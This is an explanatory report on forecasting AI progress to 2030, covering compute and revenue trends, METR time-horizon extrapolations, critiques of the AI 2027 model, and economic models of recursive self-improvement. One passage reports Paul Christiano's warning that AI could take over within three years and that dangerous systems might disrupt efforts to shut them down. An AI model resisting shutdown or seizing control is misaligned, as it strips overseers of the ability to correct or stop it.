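Revenue has so far grown about as fast as the cost of training. Todd calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic accounts for most of the acceleration. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Todd thinks Anthropic's growth could slow to the industry's rate now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

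The cloud companies that build most data centres have less room to keep raising their capital spending, which has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors to cover the difference.

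AI developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which is another source of growth that has a limit. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the operational total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and their computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new chip capacity, they would need all of it by about the middle of 2029.

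After that, fourfold annual growth in compute would require the whole industry to buy chips faster. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so capital spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Epoch suggests spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would then grow to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than 15% of current world output. Investors could hardly finance this unless AI had already begun to speed up economic growth. Compute growth at the leading companies will therefore probably slow before the end of 2030, though a fixed annual budget would still buy more and better chips every year.

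### Power, chips and construction

Epoch's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined how electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency (the unavoidable delays as signals move within and between chips) could limit the growth of AI training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. As The Decoder explained, that would be about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and the biggest obstacles are power and chip production.

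Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. If training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025, a company would reach that size in spring 2029. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the date would be early 2032. The 2024 conclusion therefore depends on training compute continuing to grow faster than chip sales.

Limits on power supply have not yet slowed the growth of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the largest data centre's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at one site doubled every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds the current record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. At the recent pace, the record would reach about 6 million by then, so growth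 at single sites will slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion. However, companies can spread a training run over several sites.

Larger data centres take longer to build. One that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year between the decision to invest and the finished cluster. If so, a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend puts around 2030 would arrive around 2035. Companies could still grow training compute fivefold for a year or two by moving chips from other work into training, but that too is a one-time gain.

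Growth in AI chip sales has already slowed from the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Rental prices suggest that chips are scarce. They had been falling about 30% a year, but Todd reported that they rose 30% over four months in early 2026.

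### Data

Pretraining needs more text as models grow, but the supply of human-written text is limited. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* expects natural text to run out between about 2027 and 2029, just as growth in training compute becomes three to four times slower. Progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT might then take 20 to 25 years. The forecast depends on reinforcement learning mostly drawing out abilities that a model already has from pretraining, and on AI not reaching some crucial level before then.

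Synthetic data and practice tasks can replace some human-written text, mostly where a computer can check the answer. A shortage of human-written text would therefore probably slow progress less in mathematics and programming than in work that depends on judgement.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) judged that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all follow their trends to 2030. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. The outlook for funding looks worse in the May 2026 estimates of developers' compute, because they show how soon the leading companies could use up the world's spare chips.

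### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues turned the limit on compute into a delay. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

horizon ∝ (A × C)^0.454

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When it grows tenfold, AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, grows 2.8-fold. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute, so slower growth in compute slows efficiency gains too.

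If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, the horizon doubles about every six and a half months. If compute growth slows to 2.2-fold a year, half the original rate on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth eventually falls to 1.9-fold and the horizon doubles about every 13 months.

To check the formula, the researchers compared larger and smaller models from two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the methods stay almost the same while compute varies. A single slope fitted both families well, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence limited.

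They then applied OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the projected arrival was seven years later than on the simple trend. Allowing for the levelling off lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

Those dates start from a seven-month doubling time, but horizons have since grown faster. In its November update, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, which is about two doublings short of a month of work. At the recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach a month in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast. The slowdown would then delay longer tasks and higher reliability.

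The model also assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. Adding human researchers changed little, and halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. If AI systems could find better methods with far fewer experiments, the assumption would fail and the forecast would no longer apply.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to slow AI development. A short halt would be hard to see in the data. At 14 ECI points a year, a month without progress at the frontier would leave the top score 1.2 points lower than it would otherwise have been, which is less than the three-point change in GPT-6 Astra's score after its release. If only one company stopped, its competitors could still raise the record score.

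Chips would also keep arriving during a halt. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year would have 1.4 times as much after three months and could make up part of the lost time. A lasting limit on compute would slow progress more. In the model above, halving compute growth for all 49 months to the end of 2030 would leave progress about two years behind.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years (BetaKit, 2026). That fairly describes capabilities, but growth in chip sales has already slowed and the leading companies' room to expand is shrinking. Christiano also warned of a high risk that AI takes over within three years. He thinks it could be hard to get enough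 people to agree to shut down dangerous systems, especially if those systems could disrupt the effort.

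## Extending the trend line to 2030

To use a trend to predict when an event will happen, a forecaster has to choose a measure of capability, a starting value, a growth curve, and a threshold that represents the event. Time horizons suit this better than ECI scores because the threshold can be stated in hours of human work.

### From a doubling time to a date

On an exponential curve, one formula gives the date:

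date = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold / starting value)

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so a horizon of that length is about seven doublings away (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). If each doubling takes 89 days, METR's January estimate for the period since 2024, seven would take about 20 months.

The table adds two longer doubling times, 3.6 months from METR's November update and 207 days from its original paper. The lower row starts from Naam's estimate for real research tasks at OpenAI.

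| Start | Doublings to a work-year | At 89 days | At 3.6 months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success, METR's tests, March 2026 | 7.0 | November 2027 | April 2028 | February 2030 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, real research tasks, October 2026 | 12.9 | December 2029 | August 2030 | January 2034 |

The starting values differ by a factor of 60, or 5.9 doublings. About two of those doublings come from the stricter success rate, since Mythos's 80% horizon on METR's tests was about four hours. The other four come from the gap between tests and real work, including differences in how people estimate human working time.

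The lower row also depends on AI improving at real work as fast as it does on tests. OpenAI's record is too short to check this. By the rough calculation from its success rates, the 80% horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At that pace it would reach a work-year in about 2051, but if agents had succeeded on 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the same calculation would give 2035.

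An error in the starting value matters much less than an error in the doubling time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error in a model's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. If the true starting value is twice the estimate, the date is earlier by one doubling time, which is three to seven months at the rates in the table. An error in the doubling time is repeated with every doubling, which means 13 times in the lower row.

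Some mistakes affect both the horizon estimates and the slope of the trend line. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting method METR corrected in March tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 17%, which delays a projected date by less than a month if horizons double every 89 days. But the old method also made the trend line too steep, and that error grows the further a forecaster extends the line.

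The projected date also depends on which tasks are measured. METR found that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. If the horizons for software and visual computer use both double every 3.6 months, the second will reach one work-year 19 to 24 months after the first.

### Which models the line runs through

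METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gave mid-2029 as its central estimate for when AI would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, based on the 207-day doubling time. Applying the same doubling time to o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, gives December 2028. The paper's date is probably later because it extended a line through all the models, and o3 was well above that line. The earlier date assumes that later models will stay as far above the line as o3 was, rather than fall back to it as the paper's estimate assumes.

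Kwa and colleagues tested the projection by repeating it 10,000 times for each of several sources of error. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, and in one version multiplied every human completion time by a random factor. The 80% interval was only about two years wide, though the paper ends it in mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. The interval leaves out changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty. When they used only models from 2024 and 2025, about half the probability moved to late 2026 or 2027, but they had little confidence in this result because it relied on just seven models.

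The choice of models can affect the trend line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, projects 80% horizons to the end of 2030 using only the 10 of 32 models in METR's data whose names contain "gpt". This excludes every Claude model and OpenAI's own o1 and o3. Half of the ten are versions of GPT-4 from the period when horizons barely grew. The rule is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't select models according to whether they were the best of their time.

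### Three shapes that fit the same history

Forecasters who choose a superexponential curve over an exponential one expect later doublings to come faster, because long tasks require skills similar to one another or because AI speeds up research. Those who choose an S-curve expect growth to level off at a ceiling, with the largest absolute gains at the inflection point and smaller ones after it.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves, two of them superexponential, to METR's test results up to GPT-5.2. The curves predicted the results about equally well but gave very different dates for when AI models would complete longer tasks with 50% success.

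| Curve | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028–May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031–October 2033 |
| Superexponential, power law | January 2028 | May 2027–January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028–January 2033 |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027–October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028–March 2032 |
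| S-curve | almost never | | almost never | |

Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, including nights and weekends. With METR's working month of 167 hours, the exponential curve would reach the one-month mark about nine months earlier.

By the end of 2030, the central estimate of the horizon is below a month on the S-curve, six or seven years on the exponential, and more than 125 years on either superexponential curve. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the outset, so they contain almost no information about whether or when this would happen.

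Estimates of the 80% horizon also differ. In the discussion under Moss's analysis, Thomas Kwa of METR compared three values for what he thought was Claude Opus 4.5: 42 minutes by METR's method, about 110 by Moss's method for a task of average difficulty for its length, and about 5 for a task picked at random. The figure for random tasks is lower because unusually hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 5 to 110 minutes would take about 16 months.

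In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued for the S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's squared error was less than a tenth that of METR's exponential. But they measured the errors in working time, while METR measured them in proportion to each horizon. Their method therefore gives great weight to the few models with long horizons and almost none to GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

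An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On the paper's task suite, tdko lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. These models came out on either side of the inflection date, so the curve's ceiling was between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 models, had already reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the newer suite in the month the paper appeared.

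Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. As one levels off, the other can keep the total growing. They put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

That makes the autumn of 2026 a test of the model. METR's 207-day trend, starting from o3, gives about eight hours for July. Reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, so the model's limit is about 16 hours, plus any further gains in basic ability. METR put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The November tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but the predicted plateau had not appeared by then. An S-curve with a later inflection point would still fit. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show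 how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and Moss's results support their point about fragility.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The best-known superexponential projection comes from the AI Futures Project. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and in a large share of the simulations each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The model then moved the forecast date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

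Leaving out that last step, the time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of 2029. The choice of threshold also hardly matters on this curve. The two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, put the 80% horizon that a superhuman coder needs at 1.5 months and 10 years respectively. The superexponential curve reaches those thresholds at 29 and 37 months, less than eight months apart, while an exponential curve with the same first doubling reaches them 28 months apart.

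In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity after the first doubling time divided by 10%, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could handle only nanosecond tasks would reach infinity on the same day. The simulations also treated the starting horizon and the 10% as exactly known, although the forecast did not explain why it chose 10%, and that figure has a huge effect on the result.

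Titotal also found that one argument for the curve counted against it. The forecasters had noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they did when GPT-4 came out. If so, newer models appear early on METR's chart relative to older ones, which makes progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) rejects most of the criticisms but reports that fixing the errors found by titotal and another critic, along with some smaller changes, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The fixes that came directly from titotal accounted for nine months of the delay.

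On the nanosecond example, the group replied that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI already is. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve later. This answers the example well but leaves open how fast the doublings should shorten. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, shortening each by 8% instead of 10% makes the horizon reach infinity 11 months later, and 8% is close to the median that Lifland later adopted.

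He defends the shape mainly on theoretical grounds. One argument is that an AI better than people at every task length must have an infinite horizon. He also thinks that long projects rely on the same skills: planning, dividing up the work, and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these for month-long projects should soon manage longer ones. Titotal doubts this, because AI learns from examples, and short tasks have far more examples and tutorials than long ones.

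Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises steadily on tasks longer than 30 minutes, so METR's tasks show no sign that successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. But Lifland expects this effect to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, which are longer than nearly all of METR's tasks at the time. By his own estimates of difficulty, the curve in *AI 2027* rose too fast at short horizons, so the case for the curve depends on what happens at those longer ones.

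A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that AI does not need an infinite horizon to be superhuman, only one longer than a person could achieve in a lifetime. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours. If the horizon grows exponentially from 16 hours in March 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches 80,000 hours in November 2029. Early dates therefore do not depend on a superexponential curve if the recent rate lasts, but they do if growth returns to its older rate.

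### How long a horizon would be enough

The trend does not show what horizon an AI needs to automate research. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees become useful to a company after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. They did not claim that it could replace a research team. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the horizon he thinks is needed from three years to one, which brought his forecast forward without any change in how fast AI was improving.

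The next table applies the formula to these thresholds, starting from 16 hours in March 2026. Moss associates the 125-year figure with the AI Futures Project's milestone for automated coding.

| Horizon required | Chosen by | At 3.6 months | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Kwa and colleagues | March 2027 | February 2028 |
| 1.5 months | Jurkovic, for *AI 2027* | May 2027 | June 2028 |
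| 1 year | Kokotajlo, after the cut | April 2028 | February 2030 |
| 3 years | Kokotajlo, before the cut | October 2028 | January 2031 |
| 10 years | Lifland, for *AI 2027* | April 2029 | January 2032 |
| 125 years | AI Futures Project, according to Moss | May 2030 | February 2034 |

At the recent rate, AI passes all these thresholds before 2031. At the older rate, it passes only those of a year or less, and Kokotajlo's change moves the date from just after the end of 2030 to ten or eleven months before the end of 2030. The thresholds from *AI 2027* are for 80% success, and starting from Mythos's 80% horizon of four hours would add two doublings, or 7 to 14 months.

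Some forecasters think humans could still do most research even after AI reaches very long time horizons. A commenter under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought a 50% horizon of one year was very likely too short to automate AI research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected AI to reach horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

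The post estimated that horizons on such tasks were between a month and several years on 1 March 2026, just after Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks was measured at 12 hours. A commenter on the forum copy objected that a huge team could finish many of these projects even if each person worked only briefly and knew little about the whole. The tasks are much shorter when measured by the time each person would need. METR applies the same reasoning when it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task.

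A threshold in hours is therefore incomplete without a description of the work. If automating research requires AI that can do a work-year of choosing directions and judging unclear results, AI could become able to do a work-year of checkable programming in 2028 and still be unable to automate research.

### Whether a few years of data can support four more

A more general objection is that the record is too short to support a forecast of this length, whichever curve is fitted to it. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019, and the faster growth since 2024 has lasted about three years.

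One way to test the objection is to extend the trend from an earlier date and compare the result with a later measurement. Astra came out 505 days after o3. At the long-run doubling time of 207 days, o3's 110 minutes should have grown to about 10 hours. Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days based on models from 2024, which gives 21 hours. The measured value was about a working week, roughly four times the first estimate and twice the second, ignoring the change of tasks. After 17 months, a third of the time from December 2026 to the end of 2030, the method was right about the direction and off by one or two doublings. An extrapolation to 2030 could still be too high, even though both of these were too low.

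Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) argues that people who expect the trend to bend must explain why it would bend soon. Its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*. He collects cases in which experts wrongly predicted that a trend would flatten, including years of forecasts that additions of solar power would soon level off. Because he chose cases in which the predictions failed, they do not show how often such predictions fail. He also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h once nobody had a reason to pay for the next kind of engine.

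Alexander recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. It says that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his version, a trend that has lasted T months has a T / (T + s) chance of lasting another s months. The chance of lasting 49 more months is 66% for growth since February 2019 and 42% for the faster growth since the start of 2024. The rule does not determine which of these is "the trend", and a change of pace could mean faster or slower growth.

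The AI Futures Project replied to titotal that the alternative to a model is "vibes". Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, relies on some view of when AI might do a lawyer's work, even if they never write down a probability. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, agrees with much of the critique but defends using imperfect models. Its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero in his own runs of the simulation. This is a reasonable way to use such a model, since a user can reject one assumption and see how much the date changes. But it does not answer titotal's complaint that people were making life decisions based on a result whose most influential number had no stated justification.

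Lindy's law is also meant for cases where forecasters know nothing about the causes of a trend, and they know something about the causes of AI progress. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and half as fast after that, which is roughly what Whitfill and colleagues' model implies if the growth of computing power halves. Starting from 16 hours on METR's tests, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year in August 2028 instead of April 2028. Starting from 16 minutes on real research tasks, it would get there in spring 2033 instead of August 2030. Unless AI speeds up research enough to offset the slowdown, the forecast based on tests would hardly change, but the forecast for real work would move well past 2030.

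## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Slower growth in computing power would matter less if AI took over enough of the research. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and according to Marketplace, perhaps 80% of that speed-up was because of AI. The speed-up could fade as improvements get harder to find, or it could grow as each better AI helps to build the next.

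### The feedback equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that researchers now apply to AI software:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale. Software means everything besides more compute that makes AI better: algorithms, training data, and the programs around a model. A doubles when a company can run twice as many AI systems of the same capability on the same chips, or makes another improvement that is just as useful.

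The exponent λ measures the loss from working in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 52% if λ is 0.6, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% unless research effort rises.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire staff and buy equipment. Once AI does all of it, better software also means more or better researchers. If R rises in proportion to A, the formula becomes:

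growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, slows down if it is below 1, and stays exponential if it equals 1.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. If β is 0.4, then λ − β is 0.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.8, the difference is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

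| Improvement in software | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 32-fold | 15 | 20 | 27 |
| 1,024-fold | 23 | 40 | 81 |
| about 1 million-fold | 29 | 80 | 404 |
| infinite | 31 | never | never |

AI does all the research in every column, but progress slows in the last one. In his original statement, Good treated an intelligence explosion as certain once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

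Growth can speed up at different rates for the same ratio r. If λ and β were both half as large as in the example with r = 1.5, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the one before, and the limit would be about 60 months away instead of 31.

### Why no real process reaches the limit

With r at 1.5, the twentieth doubling in the example takes about nine days and the fortieth about 13 hours. By then the software would be a trillion times as good as at the start. This is possible only if improvements of that size exist and people or AI systems can find, test and install each one within hours.

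In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) note that no software could make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert. Their model therefore lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, until r reaches zero at a ceiling and progress stops.

They estimate the distance to the ceiling by comparing AI with human learning. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years uses about 10²⁴ in all. If an AI able to automate AI research took 10²⁸ operations to train, it would have learned 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. They also think human learning could be far more efficient, because people spend much of their lives on other subjects, their teaching materials could be better, and they can share what they know only through slow language. Including rough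 guesses for each of these factors gives a ceiling between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Even the lowest estimate of the ceiling, a millionfold gain, is more than 1,000 times larger. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to that ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty.

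### Estimates of r from the past

Researchers can estimate r from historical data, even though people did the research. Progress is steady when growing research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. In that case, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

Epoch AI used this kind of evidence for computer vision, where the data was better than for language models. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, so r was about 1.4. Davidson and Houlden start from this figure and adjust it to forecast a situation in which AI has replaced the researchers and compute no longer grows.

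| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining add to the gain | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that each new scale of hardware brought | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

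The reduction from 3 to 1.7 has the clearest numerical basis. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's figure was nine months, and 3 × 9/16 is about 1.7.

Most of the other steps rest on judgement. In the second row, Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2, where small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With 1.7, the same adjustments would have ended at about 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. They put r anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 and give about a 60% chance that progress would speed up, at least initially. Earlier writers on both sides were much more confident. Davidson and Daniel Eth had previously argued, in another Forethought paper, that returns high enough for an explosion were plausible.

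Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They used a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and estimated that research effort, counting both staff and compute for experiments, had also roughly tripled each year. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, the best guess in the Epoch essay on efficiency, the same calculation gives 2.1.

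### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

The equation with R proportional to A describes full automation. For AI that does only part of the research, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. Acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in human staff or compute, if

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

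Epoch's data suggest that gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms substitute for compute one for one. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

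Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff using the newest model in spring 2026 reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is 9% per point. The threshold would have required more than a ninefold increase, so they conclude that the feedback was not strong enough to sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

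They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But the average could hide a recent change. If the whole gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would have been 19% per point, well above the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on r. With r at 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 7%, below even the 9% average.

The estimate of r could also be too high. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute makes up much of research effort, effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, and the same gains in efficiency imply a lower r. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the share is. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration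 "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences independently derived a closely related threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). The paper defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an epidemic. It is the research productivity that a small gain in AI feeds back into later development, divided by the productivity lost because further progress has become harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, they die out.

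On this account, fast progress does not prove that feedback is self-sustaining. A company with huge amounts of compute can advance quickly with a reproduction number below 1, while feedback just above 1 may at first be too slow to notice. Companies that are each below the threshold can also be above it together. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gain at one also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The number for the pair is then 1.1, which a calculation for Anthropic alone could miss.

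### How much progress a year could bring

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulation when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and that progress then speeds up or slows down according to r. The simulation gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress means a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, from software and compute combined.

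At the median values, most of this comes from the initial jump in research speed. The ratio r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after seven or eight doublings, when the pace has risen by only about a sixth. The first year would still produce roughly 26 doublings of software, equal to a little over three years of overall progress. If full automation makes research several times faster from the first day, a company could therefore experience something like an intelligence explosion even with r barely above 1.

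The simulation probably overstates the size of the jump, because AI systems built before full automation would already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the boost builds up gradually over five years, and their broad conclusions held. They also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. Their assumption that compute stays constant pushes the estimate in the other direction, since a company with much better AI would probably earn more and buy more chips.

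The simulation starts from full automation, so all these probabilities depend on that having arrived. If it arrived in 2028, two years would remain for the acceleration before the end of 2030, but if it arrived in late 2030, even a very fast acceleration would come mostly too late.

### Experiments need chips

Copying an AI researcher is much easier than building a chip. If a company multiplied its research staff by a thousand without buying more compute, each researcher would have only a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The AI researchers also need chips to run on. Experiments already use most of the available compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

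Davidson and Houlden represent research effort as a combination of labour L and experimental compute C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

With α set at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, researchers who think 30 times as fast raise the pace of progress 30^0.5, or 5.5-fold. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8-fold, because they work in parallel. Together, 900 times as much labour makes progress 15 times as fast. AI researchers' survey answers suggested increases of 10-fold to 28-fold, and the simulation uses a range of 2 to 32 in case those estimates are wrong.

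This formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though at a falling rate. Labour and compute might complement each other more strictly. For example, if research effort equalled 2 / (1/L + 1/C) and C stayed at 1, no amount of labour would raise research effort above 2, and multiplying labour by 900 would achieve little more than multiplying it by 20. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute from how companies respond to changing prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

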